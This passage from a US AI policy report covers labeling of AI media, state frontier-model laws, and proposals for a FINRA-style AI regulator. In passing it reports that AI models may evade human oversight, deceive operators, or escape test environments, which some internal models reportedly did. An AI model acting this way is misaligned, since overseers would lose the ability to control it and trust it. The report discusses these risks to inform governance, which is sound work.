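If platforms label only some AI images, viewers may also take the rest for authentic. Platforms that rely on creators to declare their use of AI will miss those who intend to deceive, and detection software makes mistakes. The brief describes secure digital signatures, which record an image's origin when it is made, as more promising. These need wide adoption by industry, which governments could mandate.

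The brief noted that there was little direct evidence on labels for AI-generated media. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) provided some evidence from two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, either unlabeled or with one of several labels. Participants then said how likely they were to share or otherwise engage with the post and, after an unrelated task, whether they believed its claims.

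In the first experiment, which had 3,223 participants, labels reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a small effect. A plain "AI-Generated" label reduced it by 0.14 and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. In the second experiment, which had 4,356 participants, a label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead reduced belief by 0.34. But the plain AI label did not significantly change people's willingness to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment.

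Labels on text may have even less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about who wrote it. The arguments increased support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people told that AI was the author, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, accuracy ratings or willingness to share the argument.

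These results support a modest version of the committee's proposal. Visible marks would probably make people a little more skeptical of fake images, but would do little to stop those images from spreading. The image experiments used only misleading pictures, so they could not measure how much marks might reduce belief in accurate ones. The text experiment used factual arguments with the errors corrected, and readers have little reason to reject a sound argument because AI wrote it. That experiment gives no reason to extend visible marks to text, which the framework did not propose. Machine-readable marks could still help platforms find AI images and add a stronger warning to the deceptive ones.

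### Three state laws on frontier developers

Three states have since imposed duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Only California's law was in force in early December 2026.

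| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

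The state laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress could still override them. A bipartisan House draft would preempt state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June.

The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same requirement. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including models offered for download, and place the heaviest duties on developers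 with annual revenue above $500 million. The requirement resembles the MIT committee's proposal, but it lets the developer choose which uses to mention, whereas the committee suggested that government could ask about particular ones.

The states' rules on in-house use go well beyond the language-model brief. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they arrange. According to the California State Assembly, the bill's final amendments removed these summaries from the public disclosures and made them confidential.

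Illinois's law comes closest to the auditing that the framework discusses. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety and transparency requirements, including whether it has followed its own safety framework, but does not certify that a model is safe. Certifying safety would be harder because the methods for evaluating severe risks and a body of certified assessors do not yet exist, as the Institute for Security and Technology noted in its review of a federal plan proposed by OpenAI.

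None of the three laws requires a pilot before release or general monitoring of how customers use a model. They focus on catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A résumé screener that unlawfully rejected applicants would not meet that definition, so the employer, the tool's maker and the model's provider would still have to settle their responsibilities under discrimination law and their contracts.

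## How the framework was received, and how US policy tested its ideas up to 2026

### Coverage in December 2023

Early coverage mostly repeated MIT's announcement. AI Business, a trade publication, took its Huttenlocher quotation from MIT News. Its report, which Data Center Knowledge reprinted on December 20 as *MIT Experts Call for Expanded AI Governance and Regulation* (2023), said that companies building general-purpose systems like ChatGPT would have to identify a system's intended purpose before release. This is misleading because the framework asks providers in general to state a purpose, but makes separate suggestions for general-purpose systems, the products then in the news, whose uses nobody can fully list. Brown's summary for MIT's business school, *MIT experts recommend policies for safe, effective use of AI*, also gave the rule about stated purposes without mentioning the separate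 suggestions.

Some early criticism came from anonymous readers of Slashdot, a technology site that relayed MIT News's announcement. One argued that companies had always found new uses for data collected for a stated purpose, and would do the same with AI. Another doubted self-regulation because it had not prevented predatory lending or the financial crisis of 2007–2008, but someone replied that FINRA oversees brokers, not mortgage lenders. A third thought the framework would protect OpenAI by moving liability to users. This is mistaken, because the committee would generally hold the provider responsible unless the provider proved otherwise. The objection about stated purposes is better, although the committee would apply the law to what a system does, regardless of the purpose its provider had declared.

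American policymakers later took up ideas that resemble the committee's. The resemblance is not evidence that the ideas came from MIT, because the United States regulated by sector long before 2023 and FINRA is an obvious model for anyone designing a private regulator.

### Existing agencies after *Chevron*

The committee expected agencies to apply laws that Congress had mostly written before modern AI existed. In 2023 agencies still had some help from the courts, because the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* required judges to accept the responsible agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, though they may find an agency's view persuasive, and Congress can still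 give an agency discretion.

Suppose the FDA declared that software that renews prescriptions is a medical device, and the company offering it sued. Before the Supreme Court's 2024 Loper Bright decision, the FDA would have needed only a reasonable reading of an unclear definition. Now it would have to persuade the court that its reading is the best one.

The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* points to further constraints on agencies from recent Supreme Court decisions. Companies can challenge a rule when it first causes them concrete harm, and have stronger procedural protections when an agency acts against them. The article predicts that industry self-regulation will become one of the main forms of AI governance in the United States, because agencies are weaker and Congress is slow.

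The loss of *Chevron* weakens the MIT plan most where an agency claims power over something the statute does not clearly describe, such as the general-purpose model underneath a lender's software. An agency can still tell the lender that credit law covers a decision made with that software, because the law already covers the decision. For general-purpose models, new legislation matters more than it did when the committee wrote.

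### Which sectors do federal AI documents cover?

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether federal attention goes to the sectors most at risk from AI. They used 684 federal documents about AI, dating from January 2020 to January 20, 2026 and including proposals as well as enacted laws. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored each document for how fully it covered 14 sectors and 24 kinds of risk. The project that produced the scores chose this model after comparing several models with human reviewers on six documents. Hung and colleagues compared the scores with a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5.

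For their basic measure, the researchers convert the experts' rating to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtract the proportion of documents on that risk that mention the sector. For example, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and scams, a rating of 5, which converts to 1. Only 20% of the documents covering fraud mentioned finance, so the gap would be 0.8. To get one score for each sector, the researchers square its 24 gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. A second version of the score also accounts for how much detail the documents provide.

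| Sector | Documents mentioning it | Share of those describing specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 | 69% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 39% |

In the second version, the gaps were largest for finance and health care. Experts gave finance a median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents in each broad category of risk mentioned finance.

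These are two of the fields in which the MIT committee most trusted existing regulators, but the result does not show that the regulators have failed. The collection generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about AI, which are the laws the committee wanted to use. If a bank regulator applied ordinary lending law to an algorithm and wrote nothing new, its work would not appear in the data. Hung and colleagues give a similar warning, and add that the scores rank sectors without measuring the size of any gap in regulation. They still think finance and health care deserve a closer look, because general rules may miss problems such as decisions nobody can explain.

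### The White House's advice to Congress in March 2026

Like the MIT committee, the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) favors governing AI through existing agencies. It says Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should rely on regulators who know their subject and on "industry-led standards". The committee had allowed for a new agency and wanted public standards for audits. The White House document does not mention MIT.

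The White House says states should not unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it. This resembles the committee's central rule that activities should be treated similarly with or without AI, but the committee accepted stricter rules where AI can do what people cannot, such as watching a whole city at once. The White House's wording would leave states less room for such rules.

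The committee and the White House differ most over companies that build general-purpose models. The committee suggested heavier liability for providers that ignored foreseeable misuse. The White House wants Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". If an employer used a model to reject applicants unlawfully, the employer would be liable under either approach. If a state also fined the model's provider, the committee would ask what the provider could have foreseen and prevented. The White House would apparently rule out the fine regardless, but it would also let states enforce general laws against developers, so the boundary is unclear.

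The White House also proposes few duties for providers. Services that minors are likely to use would need some form of age check and features to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. But providers would have no general duty to install guardrails, submit to audits or declare whether a model is meant for uses like medical advice. For frontier models, the White House proposes only that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand them and plan for any dangers, in consultation with the developers. States could not regulate AI development, which would threaten the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed.

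### A FINRA for frontier models

By the summer of 2026 the administration was considering a new regulator after all. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that an executive order in early June asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. That month the government also imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request, and both companies thought the demands were excessive.

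The same article reported that in July the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under the plan, an independent body would vet the safety of AI models and, like FINRA, report to the SEC. It was unclear how the body would test models, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a more detailed plan on July 14. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain how it would work in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release to an industry-funded body, which would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States. Hassabis thus answered questions about membership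 and funding that the MIT committee had left open. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan.

Administration officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization for makers of the most advanced models, but it then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Senators were meanwhile discussing a different approach, a legal "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could have asked developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Those talks had also stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

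On the same day, President Trump announced a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent outside auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort.

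The accord has little in common with FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for brokers. A broker that FINRA expels can rarely stay in business, and the SEC can overrule FINRA. An AI company that breaks a promise Trump called "morally binding" risks only its reputation.

### Speed and expertise

The main argument for a FINRA-style body is the one Huttenlocher made in 2023, that regulators need to respond quickly to a complicated technology. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier expands on it in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He argues that the government knows less about AI than the companies do, that its procedures are too slow, and that its institutions are poorly suited to make the investment needed to develop methods for testing models. He adds that other countries might accept an independent body's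 results more readily than the US government's.

Figures from Hung and colleagues support the point about speed less than they appear to. Several federal measures took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, and the slowest took 664 days, while OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 less than 100 days apart. But the slowest measure was a law on flood forecasting that named AI as a possible subject of research. It shows how long Congress can take, but is little evidence of how fast an expert agency could update a test.

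Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy support the idea in principle but worry about industry funding, which they compare with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA guards against capture by requiring its board to have more public members than industry members, though the public members may also develop conflicts of interest. The three would let companies pay for shared testing tools but not for writing standards.

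They also identify problems that FINRA has never had. A body that tested every company's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be matters of national security. The science of testing frontier models is unsettled, and a certificate means less when the product keeps changing. Unlike Frazier, they expect US allies to be reluctant to accept standards from an American body funded by industry. That reluctance seems more likely if the body is funded as Hassabis proposed.

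Antitrust law is another obstacle, and *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats it as the main legal limit on self-regulation. Competitors who agree on rules for their market may be keeping others out of it.

### What happened to self-regulation in finance

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses the history of securities regulation to argue against a single FINRA for AI. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 largely let stock exchanges govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. The Maloney Act extended the system to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, which led to the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor.

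Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the private bodies. More of their rules and disciplinary decisions needed federal approval or review, and the SEC gained more power to change their rules. The private bodies still did much of the daily work, but the government increasingly decided the rules. Cato accepts that some of this was justified.

The Constitution also generally bars Congress from giving coercive power to a private body without supervision, though courts have allowed private regulators when public officials keep the final say. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could block a model's release would have similar power over a company's business. It might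 be unconstitutional if weakly supervised, but strong supervision would add the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

Cato would therefore have private bodies, each specializing in a particular risk, develop standards and test models under an agency that already knows the field. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might supervise the body for cyber risks, and the Department of Health and Human Services the one for biological risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal AI testing center, would set minimum tests and decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. Government agencies would either impose penalties and bans on release themselves or review them before they took effect.

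This plan is closer to the MIT committee's first principle than the FINRA plan because it builds on existing agencies. It also separates fast technical work from the slower process that a ban requires. However, companies might look for the most lenient supervisor, as Cato acknowledges, and a general-purpose model would have to meet several bodies' requirements at once.

### Who should set the standards?

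Twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, objected to letting companies write the rules at all. In a letter to the Senate on September 16, 2026, signed and posted by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

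Huttenlocher had offered government oversight of a self-regulatory body as a safeguard, but this would probably not satisfy the letter's signers if companies still drafted the standards. The signers might accept private testers, since they asked for independent evaluation but did not require the government to do it.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a division of this kind on October 7. NIST would set standards for frontier models, government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies complied. An aide suggested that officials with national security expertise might test whether a model could help design a weapon, while outside groups might test whether AI agents deceive their operators, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety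 framework* (2026). The proposal had no legislative text and left enforcement undecided, which is a large omission because NIST does not regulate companies.

Alexis (2026) reported in *AI regulation push gains steam ahead of midterms* that in late October advocates of AI safety laws thought their chances would improve if Democrats won control of Congress in the November 3 midterms, but that they still faced large obstacles.

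### Risks that arise before deployment

All these plans for frontier models address a problem that the MIT committee's central rule does not cover. The rule applies when someone uses AI in a regulated activity, but a model that can find serious software flaws or help design a pathogen is dangerous while it is still on its developer's computers. Thieves might copy it, or it might get out of a test environment, as the Cato Institute notes some internal models recently did. No bank or hospital would have used the model by then, so financial and medical regulators would have no reason to examine it.

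The committee's other measures do not fill the gap either. Stated purposes and pilots apply when a provider is preparing to release a system, and the brief on language models proposes few requirements for companies that keep general models in-house. Liability might make a developer more careful, but it works poorly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. The framework names security as a priority and gives deepfakes as an example, but they are a much smaller danger than an engineered epidemic.

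The framework's best reply is its suggestion of a new agency for whatever existing agencies do not cover, which clearly includes dangerous capabilities in an unreleased model. A frontier-model agency could also be as narrow as the committee wanted, because it would deal with a handful of companies and would not need any expertise in hiring or lending.

The reply is weaker than it looks because the framework addresses uses of AI that no agency oversees, and an unreleased model may not have a use yet. Protection against the most severe risks would also depend on one of the framework's most tentative proposals.

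Cato's plan suggests that existing agencies could handle cyber and biological risks without a new one. Loss of control is harder to assign to an existing agency. Cato lists it among the dangers but names no agency to supervise tests for it, and no established field of regulation covers it. Federal documents have given it little attention so far. Of the 684 that Hung and colleagues examined, 38 addressed the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, and only ten of those described specific measures in any detail.
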